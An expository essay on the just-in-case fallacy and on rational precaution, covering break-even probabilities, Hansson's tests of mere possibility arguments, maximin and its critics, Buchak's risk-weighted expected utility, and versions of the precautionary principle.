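# The just-in-case fallacy and the case for precaution

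## What the fallacy is and how to test an argument from possibility

The just-in-case fallacy, or worst-case scenario fallacy, is the error of recommending a precaution because a bad outcome is possible, without weighing how probable the outcome is or the precaution's drawbacks. People argue this way about vaccines, terrorism and nuclear power, and critics say that those who warn about artificial intelligence do too. The charge can be hard to assess because many sensible precautions also guard against things that will probably never happen.

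The name comes from popular writing on logic. In *Just In Case Fallacy*, an entry in the online catalogue Logically Fallacious, the social psychologist Bo Bennett describes an argument "based on the worst-case scenario rather than the most probable scenario", which lets fear override reason. He gives its logical form as: accepting claim X would be a good idea because event Y is possible. In his first example, a friend tells Maury to wear a helmet when he plays chess because he might get excited, fall off his chair and crack his head open. In the second, someone urges a listener to accept Christianity in case Hell is real. Bennett makes an exception when a person can reasonably conclude that preparing for the worst case is the soundest course in cost-benefit terms. He adds that the fallacy is common on the internet but that he could find no academic source for it.

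Read literally, the definition covers far too much. Any given house will most probably not burn down this year, so a homeowner who buys fire insurance is acting on the worst case rather than the most probable one. So is a driver who fastens a seat belt. Only the exception keeps these choices from counting as fallacies, and it relies on two things the definition omits, the probability of the harm and the burden of guarding against it. The actual error is leaving those out, and it matters little which scenario is most probable.

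Expected value is the standard way to combine the probabilities of an action's possible outcomes with their gains and losses. It is the sum of the outcomes' values, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* gives the example of a game that costs $1 to play and pays $3 if a fair coin lands heads. The player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind, so the expected value of playing is (2 × 1/2) + (−1 × 1/2), or 50 cents, compared with zero for not playing.

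That calculation needs probabilities. Decision theorists call a decision one "under risk" when the decision maker knows the probabilities of the outcomes, and one "under uncertainty" (often "Knightian" uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight) when nobody can assign them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), points out that pure cases of risk hardly exist outside textbook dice and coins. Treating a real decision as one under risk simplifies it. The simplification does little damage for house fires, which have long records behind them, but it may do a lot for a technology that nobody has built yet.

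### The break-even probability

Suppose a harm has probability p and would cause a loss of L, and a precaution that fully prevents it costs C. Without the precaution the expected loss is p × L, and with it the loss is C for certain. The precaution is worth its cost when p × L is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L, the break-even probability.

Weather forecasters have used this rule since the 1960s. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard such as a freezing day, which has a 1 in 30 chance of occurring each day. It causes a loss of 1 unit without protection, and protection costs 0.1 units per day. The break-even probability is 10 percent and the actual chance is about 3 percent, so protecting every day is a mistake. Over thirty days it costs 3 units, while doing nothing costs 1 unit on average.

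Many precautions only work part of the time. If a precaution removes a fraction e of the harm, it is worth taking only if p × e × L > C, so the break-even probability rises to C/(e × L). Alena Høye of TØI, a Norwegian transport research institute, pooled 55 studies and found that bicycle helmets reduce serious head injury by 60 percent among cyclists who crash, according to the institute's *Bicycle helmets*. The remaining numbers are illustrative. Suppose wearing a helmet costs 20 cents a ride in money and nuisance, and a serious head injury is as bad as losing $1 million. The break-even probability is then 0.20/(0.6 × 1,000,000), or one in 3 million. If the chance of such an injury on an unhelmeted ride is one in a million, the helmet prevents 60 cents' worth of expected harm for 20 cents, so it is worth wearing.

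Suppose Maury wears the same helmet to play chess. The injury would be just as bad, and we can generously assume that the helmet works just as well. But the chance that a chess player falls and fractures his skull is perhaps one in a billion per game, about 300 times below the break-even point. Bennett emphasizes the ridicule a helmeted chess player would suffer, which does add to C, but the helmet would not be worth 20 cents even if nobody laughed.

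Insurance is less simple than Bennett's exception suggests. Take a $300,000 house with a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a year, and a premium of $450. The expected loss is only $300, so if only dollars mattered, the owner should refuse the policy. The same would be true of nearly all policies, because an insurer that has to cover its own costs will nearly always charge more than the expected loss. The policy is reasonable because L should measure how much the loss matters to the owner. For most people, losing their home would be more than a thousand times as bad as paying $450, which is enough to justify the policy when the probability is 1 in 1,000. Economists call this risk aversion. It also applies to Stephenson's freezing days, where someone who mainly wants to avoid the most expensive months should accept more false alarms than someone who wants the lowest average bill.

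So two people can agree on the facts and still differ over a precaution without either of them reasoning badly. Matt (2019), in *Fallacy about possible consequences of risk*, asked Bennett's site which fallacy his wife was committing when she wanted a sports bag moved from the back seat to the trunk outside a well-lit supermarket. Bennett answered that neither spouse was at fault and that they had different levels of risk aversion. That seems right about the decision, and the break-even probability is tiny because moving a bag takes a few seconds. Her stated reason, that she was not going to deal with a broken window, has the fallacious form because she cited only the outcome, but a precaution can be a good idea even when the argument for it is bad.

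### Worst-case thinking and the one percent doctrine

The best-known attack on this habit of mind comes from the security writer Bruce Schneier. Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, describes people who imagine the worst possible outcome and then act as if it were certain. He treats this as an extension of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against serious harm. He has four objections:

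1. Worst-case thinking covers only half of the cost-benefit equation, because it looks at what might go wrong and neglects what the precaution gives up.
2. It begs the question, by assuming that anyone who proposes an action must first prove the nightmare impossible.
3. It can support any position or its opposite. A nuclear plant might melt down, but without the plant the power might run out and society collapse.
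4. It validates ignorance, since it directs attention to what people can imagine and away from what they know.

The first objection is the break-even argument in words. The second is sound but incomplete. Schneier also holds that whoever proposes a change has to justify it over the status quo, and a new power plant is a change. That view is compatible with the second objection only if "justify" means something much weaker than "prove safe". The fourth objection is the weakest, because ignorance is sometimes a real feature of the situation, and a decision maker who considers only what is known will miss it.

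In *Nightmare Scenario*, the risk writer Dylan Evans (2012) calls the "one percent doctrine" one of the clearest cases of what Schneier had in mind. The journalist Ron Suskind attributes the doctrine to Dick Cheney, then US vice president. In PBS NewsHour's *The One Percent Doctrine*, Suskind read from his book, describing a November 2001 briefing about a meeting between Osama bin Laden and Pakistani nuclear scientists. Cheney reportedly said that if there was a 1 percent chance that such scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty ...", and added that the matter was "not about our analysis".

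On this account, Cheney left the estimate of the threat at 1 percent but responded as if it were certain. With a 1 percent chance of disaster, expected value supports any fully effective precaution that costs less than a hundredth of the loss. A hundredth of the loss from a nuclear explosion in a city is still enormous, so expected value could have justified a very large response. Treating a 1 percent chance as certainty raises the limit on what a precaution may cost a hundredfold, to the whole of the loss, and removes the distinction between a 1 percent threat and a 90 percent one.

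Schneier's third objection also applies to the doctrine. In his Iraq example, Saddam Hussein might use nuclear weapons he might have if the United States did not invade, but an invasion might destabilise the Middle East and kill a great many people. Anyone who put both chances above 1 percent would have to treat both as certain, and the doctrine would then give them no way to choose. In practice, somebody chooses which threats to treat as certain. Washington Monthly's *The One Percent Doctrine* (2006) observed that the Bush administration obviously did not react to every 1 percent threat as though it were a certainty.

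### Pascal's wager

Bennett's example about Hell roughly descends from a much older argument that does include the probability. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a person who cannot know whether God exists should bet that He does. If God exists, the bet wins an infinite reward, and whatever the bettor gives up is finite. The expected value of betting on God is therefore infinite at any probability above zero, while that of betting against is finite. In the terms used above, a finite cost divided by an infinite stake gives a break-even probability of zero.

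That makes it hard to dismiss the wager as a mere failure to weigh probabilities. Philosophers have generally thought that the most important objection to Pascal's table of outcomes is that it lists too few gods. Diderot remarked that an imam could reason the same way, and Bennett makes much the same point about Islam. One possible god might even punish those who wager for him and reward those who don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, borrowing a phrase from Martin, calls such a god a "perverse master". If a god like this has any positive probability and offers an infinite reward, both bets have infinite expected value and the calculation no longer favours either. The objection works by producing a second possibility that is as well supported as the first and favours the opposite choice.

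### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson turned that kind of reply into a general method, so there is an academic treatment of Bennett's fallacy under another name. *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (Hansson, 2005) discusses nanotechnology. At the time, critics feared mind-control implants and self-replicating machines, while enthusiasts promised cures for major diseases. Nobody knew whether any of these devices was feasible, let alone how probable it was, so the break-even formula could not be applied. Hansson proposed examining the arguments themselves.

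He uses the term "mere possibility argument" for an argument that draws its conclusion from the bare possibility of some effect. In the negative version, A can lead to B and B is bad, so we should not do A. In the positive version, B is good, so we should do A. Bennett has no counterpart to the positive version, but "this technology could cure cancer, so we must fund it" also leaves out the probability.

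An argument from possibility can be good. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it could be loaded. There is no reason to think it is, but he should still put it down. He would give up only a moment's fun, so C is close to zero and almost any probability that the pistol is loaded justifies the precaution. Hansson compares this with a demand to stop research on nanodevices that carry drugs to a target organ, on the ground that they might prove toxic after years of use. That argument is much weaker, because the devices might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do, and stopping the research could therefore lead to deaths.

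Sometimes the first step is to replace the word "can" with a number. In a dialogue by Hansson, one speaker says that cigarettes can kill, and the other replies that, according to the newspapers, so can eggs, meat and milk. The first speaker then says that about half of smokers die prematurely from smoking, so the argument no longer rests on mere possibility. For cases where no number is available, Hansson offers two tests.

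The test of alternative effects is to look for an opposite result of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. For example, insect-sized flying robots could be used as weapons, which looks like a reason not to develop them. But they could equally be used to gather intelligence, which might prevent conflict if reliable intelligence on both sides makes war less likely. A defender of the original argument can reply that terrorists could use the robots too, and an opponent can reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open. He notes that when the two possibilities are equally important, the test only cancels the original argument and does not establish its opposite.

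Hansson's "no less plausible" condition also holds when nobody can tell which of the two possibilities is more plausible, so applying it doesn't require estimates of probability. This keeps the test usable in deep ignorance but makes it rather permissive. Where little is known, almost any invented benefit is as plausible as a feared harm, and an opponent could use one to dismiss a serious warning. Only the requirement that the two possibilities be equally important could then rule out the invented benefit.

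The test of alternative causes is to ask whether the outcome is just as plausible without the action. Critics said that nanotechnology could open a "nano divide" between those who have it and those who don't. Any useful new technology could do that, including whichever one was funded instead, so the possibility is no argument against nanotechnology in particular. The same test applies to the hope that nanotechnology will make desalination cheap. Biotechnology might do that just as well, and without a credible outline of how either would work, the prospect supports at most research in general.

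The tests guard against two mistakes that Hansson thinks are common: considering only the possibilities that somebody has already raised, and collecting only those that favour one's own side. There is no limit to the possibilities one could raise, since almost any action could start a quarrel that ends in war. Hansson's *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* uses science and the tests together to assess the claim that the MMR vaccine might cause autism. Studies found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has proposed a plausible mechanism. That leaves only a bare possibility, and it is just as possible that riding a merry-go-round or eating ice cream with strawberries causes autism. It is also possible in this bare sense that the vaccine protects against autism.

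By 2011 Hansson had built the tests into a five-step procedure. The first step is to search for possibility arguments pointing in different directions, and the second is to have scientists make them more specific or refute them. The third is to apply the two tests. The fourth is to judge how serious the surviving arguments are, giving more weight to effects that are novel, have no limits in space or time, or interfere with complex systems such as the climate. The fifth, hypothetical retrospection, is to look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect. For example, the visitor who puts the pistol down can defend that choice even if the chamber was empty.

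## When it is rational to choose by the worst outcome

Hansson's tests can rule out a weak argument from possibility, but several serious possibilities may pass them, and someone still has to choose what to do. Decision theorists have proposed rules for choosing when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes. The best known is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Anyone who follows it acts on the worst case without asking how likely it is, which is a large part of the just-in-case fallacy. If maximin is sometimes rational, so are some arguments that appear to commit the fallacy.

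### The maximin rule

Write v(a, s) for the value of option a if the world turns out to be in state s. For each option, find the state in which v(a, s) is lowest. Then choose the option for which that lowest value is highest:

max over a of [min over s of v(a, s)]

Maximin requires only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Under option A, you either receive $100 or get shot. Under option B, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. Getting shot is worse than a slap, so a follower of maximin chooses B.

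Most people would do the same, but Sunstein, a legal scholar, points out that probabilities could reverse the choice. Suppose A has a 99.99999 percent chance of paying the $100, and B has the same chance of leading to the slap. A then carries a 1-in-10-million chance of getting shot, while B offers almost no chance of any money. By the break-even rule, A is better unless getting shot is worse than losing about $1 billion.

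Maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome, makes sense against an opponent who gains what you lose and sees your move before replying. Whichever option you choose, the opponent will bring about its worst outcome for you, so the rule gives you the best outcome you can get. The statistician Abraham Wald extended this reasoning from game theory to decisions with no opponent.

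That step is questionable, because the weather doesn't depend on who has left their umbrella at home. The philosopher John Rawls, the rule's most famous defender, conceded the point. In *A Theory of Justice* (1999; first published 1971), he compares his principles of justice to those a person would choose for a society in which "his enemy is to assign him his place". But he adds that people should not assume such an enemy exists, since they should not reason from false premises. Burglars and terrorists are more like such an enemy, because they look for the weakest point, though even they have limited knowledge and aims of their own.

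Rawls illustrates the rule with a table of gains and losses, in hundreds of dollars:

| | Circumstance 1 | Circumstance 2 | Circumstance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 1 | −7 | 8 | 12 |
| Decision 2 | −8 | 7 | 14 |
| Decision 3 | 5 | 6 | 8 |

Maximin selects decision 3, which guarantees at least $500. Decision 3 also has the highest expected value if the three circumstances are equally likely. But suppose circumstance 3 is 99 percent likely and the other two are each 0.5 percent likely. The expected value of decision 2 is then nearly $600 higher than that of decision 3, but a follower of maximin would still choose decision 3.

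### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Rawls was asking which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know what place they would have in society. He did not recommend maximin for everyday use, and wrote that it is "not, in general, a suitable guide for choices under uncertainty". Drawing on the economist William Fellner, he named three features of a situation that make the rule plausible:

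1. Nobody can know how likely the various circumstances are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The person choosing cares very little, if at all, about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that the person could hardly accept.

The first condition justifies ignoring probabilities, and the second justifies ignoring everything except the worst outcomes. Rawls considered the case for maximin strongest when all three conditions hold to the highest degree. He later thought the rule could still be sensible if the first condition held only in part, as long as the guaranteed minimum was satisfactory and the alternatives were intolerable.

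An example Rawls discusses shows why the second condition matters. One option pays either 0 or n, and the other pays either 1/n or 1. If n is 1,000, the first option pays 0 or 1,000 and the second pays 0.001 or 1. Maximin selects the second option however large n is, giving up a chance at n to raise the minimum by 1/n. Rawls answered that such choices cannot arise in designing the basic institutions of a society. That may be true, but someone deciding whether to approve a medicine or a power plant cannot assume they won't face one.

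Gardiner's *A core precautionary principle* (2006) applies the three conditions from political philosophy to environmental threats. His "Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle" calls for precautions against the worst case when all three hold and the threat is realistic. He thinks climate change qualifies because the climate system is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the costs of stabilising emissions, though large, are manageable for the world economy.

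Sunstein disputes the last of these claims. Avoiding the worst case no matter what would mean far higher energy prices and probably more unemployment and poverty, and people care a great deal about those. One defence, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes to Aldred, takes the second condition, caring little for gains, to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. On this reading, a precaution could be justified even if it caused large losses. But the defence fails if the precaution could itself lead to something comparably bad, as it might by causing deaths from deep poverty.

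Gardiner's everyday example of his principle is buying insurance, which seems a poor fit. Insurers have good estimates of how often houses burn down, so the first condition fails, and the break-even rule already justifies insurance for most homeowners. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) argues more generally that the principle doesn't match people's intuitions about precaution. It argues that a handful of different practices from navigation together match those intuitions better, and that these practices cannot be ranked on a single scale from weak to strong.

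### Harsanyi's critique and the charge of infinite risk aversion

The economist John Harsanyi thought that maximin was irrational in ordinary life and no better as a foundation for justice. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975), he imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a tedious, badly paid job in New York. The other is an interesting, well-paid job in Chicago, but it starts the next day, so taking it means flying there. The worst outcome of staying is having a poor job, and the worst outcome of going is dying in a plane crash. A follower of maximin must therefore stay in New York, however unlikely a crash is and however much better the Chicago job. Such a person could also never cross a street, drive over a bridge or get married.

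Harsanyi attributes the problem to a failure of continuity. As the chance of a crash shrinks towards zero, its influence on the decision should shrink too, but under maximin it never does. He adds that people who follow the rule still assign probabilities implicitly, even if they decline to state them. Suppose someone offers you a choice between $100 if a candidate wins the next election and $100 if the candidate does not. Choosing the first bet amounts to treating the candidate's chances as at least 1/2. Choosing by maximin likewise amounts to giving the worst possibility a probability of one or nearly one, which Cheney reportedly proposed to do openly.

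The plane example shows that maximin fails as a general rule, but Rawls never proposed it as one, and he later said that he and Harsanyi agreed on this point. Airlines have long safety records and the New Yorker cares very much about the better job, so the first two of Rawls's conditions fail. Harsanyi also objected to the restricted version. He argued that maximin gives reasonable results only where it recommends much the same thing as maximising expected utility, and that it is wrong wherever the two seriously diverge. He did accept it as a convenient approximation, for example in studies of optimal taxation.

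The economist Richard Musgrave raised the related objection that most people would accept a slightly worse minimum in return for a chance of much larger gains, and that only someone with infinite risk aversion would always refuse. Sunstein illustrates this with a choice between two options. The first has a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth and a 0.0001 percent chance of a terrible outcome. The second has a 60 percent chance of a very bad outcome and a 40 percent chance of one just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second because its worst outcome is slightly less bad.

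Sunstein nevertheless thinks the charge is mistaken, because it relies on probabilities and under Knightian uncertainty there are none. He accepts that people's choices reveal something like personal probabilities, but he denies that this makes objective uncertainty disappear. An observer could also infer probabilities from the decisions his two Labradors make about cars and strangers. Or suppose he offers you a draw from an urn of 250 balls without revealing the mix. A blue ball wins $1,000 and a green one loses $1,000. Nobody could learn how many of the balls are blue from whether you choose to draw.

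This answers Musgrave's version of the charge. But Rawls's example with 0 and n supports almost the same complaint without mentioning probability, because someone who knows nothing about the likelihoods can still see that 1,000 is far more than 1.

A lack of probabilities does not lead automatically to maximin either. *The Harsanyi-Rawls Debate (2021)* lists three other rules for such cases, including minimax regret, which selects the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the two rules using Hansson's case of a dying lake. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, be unnecessary, or fail. The lake's death counts as −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink the water counts as −5. Maximin favors doing nothing, because the worst outcome is then −12, compared with −17 if the lake is treated and dies anyway. Minimax regret favors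 adding the chemical, because unnecessary or failed treatment would leave 5 units of regret, while failing to treat a lake that treatment would have saved would leave 7.

Hansson regards doing nothing as the precautionary choice here, but rejecting a remedy because it might fail is a strange sort of precaution. The same reasoning would count against bicycle helmets, since the worst case with a helmet is a fatal crash plus the price of the helmet, which is slightly worse than a fatal crash without one.

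### How much the rule gives up

Sunstein therefore defends maximin only in a limited way. He worries that the rule is trivial when all of Rawls's conditions hold, since people should obviously pay $1 to remove an unknown chance of catastrophe. Real disputes are about expensive precautions. To apply maximin to those, its defenders would have to drop the second condition and argue that the rule holds even when people care a great deal about what they would give up by following it, a claim he does not find obvious.

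A society that followed maximin in every case could also ruin itself. Sunstein imagines one that faces 10, 20 or 1,000 potentially catastrophic hazards with unknown probabilities, and as many others that range from bad to extremely bad, with probabilities of 1 to 90 percent. It can eliminate any of them, but always at a high price. Under maximin, the society would spend its money on the catastrophic hazards, and after eliminating even one it may have nothing left for an extremely bad hazard that has a 90 percent chance of occurring.

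Sunstein proposes asking how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and what choosing by maximin would give up. Suppose one option has a best outcome of 10 and a worst of −5, while another has a best of 15 and a worst of −6. Maximin selects the first. If the difference between −5 and −6 hardly matters and 15 is much better than 10, Sunstein sees no need to follow the rule. If the difference between −5 and −6 is a matter of life and death, the rule becomes much more attractive. Maximin would also ban a technology that might bring $2 billion a year in net benefits because it might instead lose $10 million, but a regulator who can bear that loss could reasonably allow it.

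Answering these questions requires knowing roughly how much worse one outcome is than another, not just how the outcomes rank. It doesn't require probabilities, so a crude cost-benefit analysis is possible even when nobody can estimate them.

Sunstein thinks complete ignorance of the probabilities is fairly rare. More often, experts can place a probability within a range, such as between 1 and 5 percent, but can't be more precise. Knowing the break-even probability, above which a precaution is worth taking, may then be enough to decide whether to take it. A precaution that breaks even at half a percent is worth taking anywhere in that range, and one that breaks even at 10 percent isn't. Regulators need another rule only when the break-even probability falls inside the range.

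Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general, but names four conditions under which it is attractive:

1. The worst cases are very bad and not improbable.
2. The worst cases are highly improbable, but so bad that eliminating them may make sense in terms of expected value.
3. The probability distribution has a "fat tail", in which very bad outcomes are more probable than merely bad ones.
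4. Nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes.

In the first two cases, and perhaps the third, ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports the precaution. A regulator who multiplied probabilities by losses would reach the same decision without maximin, much as Harsanyi said. The fourth case is the only one in which maximin clearly adds something to cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein warns that even there, as with fat tails, eliminating the danger may be very costly or may eliminate a "miracle", an outcome with extraordinarily high payoffs that is as uncertain as the worst case. A regulator who takes unlikely disasters into account therefore has reason to consider these possible gains as well.

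### Giving worse outcomes extra weight

A person can care especially about bad outcomes and still care about other outcomes. The philosopher Lara Buchak has developed a theory of how to do this when the probabilities are known. In *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, Buchak (2019) argues that utilities and probabilities do not settle what a rational person should do. Utility measures how much someone values an outcome. People also differ in how willing they are to trade a good chance of something fairly good for a small chance of something much better, and Buchak thinks a wide range of such attitudes is reasonable.

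Order an option's outcomes from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ, with utilities u(x₁) to u(xₙ) and probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The option's risk-weighted expected utility is:

REU = u(x₁) + r(p₂ + … + pₙ) × [u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ) × [u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)]

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, since the person will get at least that. It then adds the gain in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. The risk function r rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², each uncertain gain gets a weight smaller than its probability, and the person is risk-avoidant.

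Buchak applies this to a choice between law school and music school. Success as a musician has a utility of 10, success as a lawyer has a utility of 1, and failure at either has a utility of 0. The chance of success is 0.99 in law and 0.1 in music. The expected utility of law school is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 and that of music school is 0.1 × 10 = 1, so music school is slightly better. For someone with r(p) = p², law school is worth 0.99² × 1 = 0.9801 and music school only 0.1² × 10 = 0.1. Success as a musician would need a utility of more than 98 to make music school the better choice.

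Maximin is the extreme case in which r(p) is zero for every probability below one, so only the worst outcome counts. In another of Buchak's examples, a job at a start-up has a 1 percent chance of a utility of 7, a 29 percent chance of 6, a 50 percent chance of 4 and a 20 percent chance of 1. Its expected utility is 4.01, but its value falls to about 3.1 with r(p) = p² and to 1 under maximin.

This attitude is separate from the risk aversion that makes fire insurance sensible. The utilities already include that risk aversion, and Buchak's risk function applies after they are fixed. Many people seem to choose in a way that utilities alone cannot explain. In the Allais paradox, people typically prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10 percent chance of $5 million, an 89 percent chance of $1 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million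 to an 11 percent chance of $1 million, and no assignment of utilities makes both preferences maximise expected utility. Ahmed remarks in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that the failure of expected utility to match how people choose may not matter to a theory of how they ought to choose.

Buchak sets limits on reasonable caution. Given the utilities above, someone with a 98 percent chance of success in music would be unreasonable to choose law. She speculates that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit. Maximin is beyond the limit because it gives no weight to the chance of things going well.

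These attitudes matter most for one-off decisions with very bad possible outcomes, because repeated gambles tend to average out. In Buchak's simplified climate example, an "industrious" policy gives future people a 5 percent chance of −10,000 and a 95 percent chance of 500. A precautionary policy gives them a 1 percent chance of −10,000 and a 99 percent chance of 0. The industrious policy has an expected utility of −25 and the precautionary policy −100, so the industrious policy is better by that measure. With r(p) = p^2.5, which is near her limit, the industrious policy is worth about −764 and the precautionary policy about −248, so the precautionary policy is clearly better. Maximin ranks the two policies equally, since the worst outcome is −10,000 under both.

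Buchak argues that when we choose for others without knowing their attitudes to risk, we should assume the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. For example, a carpool driver with broken seat belts needs his passengers' permission to drive them, but not to arrive late because he was fixing the belts. She admits that she cannot explain why the passengers may complain about too much risk but not about too little. If the principle is right, though, it supports considerable caution about dangers to future people, whom we cannot ask.

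All this assumes that the probabilities are known, whereas the usual argument for maximin assumes that they are not. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments (2023)*, also by Buchak, distinguishes ambiguity-aversion from risk-avoidance. Ambiguity-aversion means acting as if the probabilities are unfavourable when one cannot assign sharp ones. Risk-avoidance means giving worse outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are sharp. An ambiguity-averse person would rather draw from an urn known to hold 125 balls of each colour than from Sunstein's urn. A person who is only risk-avoidant might think the two urns equally good and refuse to draw from either.

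Buchak argues that risk-avoidance is a better foundation than ambiguity aversion for both Rawls's theory and the precautionary principle, because it picks out the ethical facts that their supporters should care about. That seems plausible, since someone who objects to gambling with a catastrophe would probably still object after learning that its chance was exactly 2 percent. If research shows that a feared harm has a probability of 1 percent, when people had been acting as if it were 20 percent, it removes the ambiguity-averse case for a precaution. A risk-avoidant person may still want the precaution, and the remaining disagreement is then about how much extra weight the harm deserves.

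## The precautionary principle and the harm that precautions do

When a danger looks serious and the science is unsettled, governments more often appeal to the precautionary principle than to a formula like Buchak's. The principle comes in several versions, which have appeared in treaties and declarations since the 1980s. Some only rule out scientific uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, while others come close to recommending precautions just in case.

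### Rio, Wingspread and their common structure

The best-known weak version is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It rules out using a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to delay cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage. This guards against treating an unproven harm as if its probability were zero, which is a real error and roughly the reverse of the just-in-case fallacy. The word "cost-effective" also makes the cost of the precaution relevant. But the principle requires very little. As Turner and Hartzell (2004) point out in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, someone who takes no precautions still complies with it, provided they don't give scientific uncertainty as their reason.

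The Wingspread Statement, from a 1998 meeting of environmentalists, is stronger. When an activity raises threats of harm to health or the environment, "precautionary measures should be taken" even if scientists have not fully established some of the causes and effects. It doesn't require the harm to be serious or the measures to be cost-effective. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Turner and Hartzell complain that the statement leaves open who must act, how much evidence amounts to a threat and how much precaution is too much. Read literally, the statement omits the probability of the harm and the cost of guarding against it, as Bennett's examples do.

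The philosopher Neil Manson noticed that all versions of the principle share a structure. A damage condition describes the harm, an epistemic condition sets how much evidence is needed that the activity would cause it, and a remedy follows if both conditions hold. Changing any of the three produces a different version. Daniel Steel gives two examples in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Under one, an activity that might lead to irreversible harm should be banned. Under the other, some scientific evidence of irreversible harm is a reason to switch to a feasible alternative, if one exists.

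Steel limits the choice of version by requiring proportionality, which means that a precaution should be as aggressive as the threat is plausible and severe. He divides this into two requirements:

1. Consistency: the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it.
2. Efficiency: among the precautions that pass the consistency test, people should prefer the less costly ones.

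His example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The precautionary principle cannot justify that war if every version that recommends preemptive war also counts against it.

### The plausibility threshold

Whether an appeal to the precautionary principle commits the just-in-case fallacy depends largely on the principle's epistemic condition, which sets how strong the evidence of a threat must be. If a bare possibility satisfies this condition, the principle is a mere possibility argument. Its defenders therefore require a threat to have some minimum credibility before it justifies any precaution. The philosopher Henry Shue calls this plausibility threshold the "anti-paranoia requirement".

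Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, explains how the threshold fits with another common idea, that graver harms require less evidence. Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, show the appeal of that idea with an experimental nuclear reactor whose meltdown would kill either ten people or ten billion. It would be absurd to demand equally strong evidence in both cases. But if the required evidence kept falling as the imagined harm grew, anyone could justify any precaution by imagining a terrible enough harm. Hopster's solution is to apply the threshold first, and to let the severity of the harm lower the standard of evidence only for threats that meet it.

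The break-even probability also falls as the possible loss grows, and Pascal could bring it down to zero by making the loss infinite. The threshold prevents this by setting a lower limit, which the break-even probability doesn't otherwise have.

Hopster contrasts two technologies. He sees no credible scientific basis for the fear that 5G mobile networks will do enormous damage to health, so that threat fails the threshold and its supposed size is irrelevant. Solar radiation management would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, and opponents worry about catastrophic side effects. He thinks they must first show good grounds for taking the worry seriously, but that even limited evidence should then be enough to hold the technology back. This example is less one-sided than he makes it, because the technology is meant to limit dangerous warming, and a ban would also have to pass Steel's consistency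 test.

The threshold need not be a number. Hopster suggests asking whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, whether experts agree, whether the system is prone to surprises and whether anything similar has happened before. Where there is a range of probabilities, he would act on the upper end, so if science supports the whole range from 0.001 to 10 percent, he would plan for 10 percent. People who know less tend to give wider ranges, so this advice can make a poorly studied threat look worse than a well-studied one. To guard against this, he requires the upper end to be scientifically realistic.

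### Whether the principle forbids everything

In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) doesn't object to weak versions of the precautionary principle like Rio's. He attacks a strong version, which requires regulation of any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He grants that a risk must meet a minimal threshold of plausibility, but argues that regulation creates risks that meet it too. Strict drug testing protects some patients from unsafe medicines but deprives others of medicines that would have saved them. A country that gives up nuclear power will probably burn more coal. The strong principle therefore forbids every option, including not regulating.

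Sunstein's figures on arsenic in American drinking water show how hard it can be to identify the cautious option. Keeping the old limit might have led to more than 100 deaths a year in the worst case. But the proposed stricter limit might have saved as few as six lives a year, at a cost of over $200 million. Spending that much may itself cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. Sunstein cites estimates of one death for every $7 million, $15 million or $50 million of regulatory cost, without endorsing any of them. On those estimates the stricter limit would cause roughly 29, 13 or 4 deaths a year, so it is unclear whether it would save lives overall.

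If the principle gives no guidance, its popularity needs explaining. Sunstein (2002), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that it seems to work because people look at only some of the risks. They mind losses more than missed gains, think of nature as benign, and pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, than to those that don't, such as heat waves.

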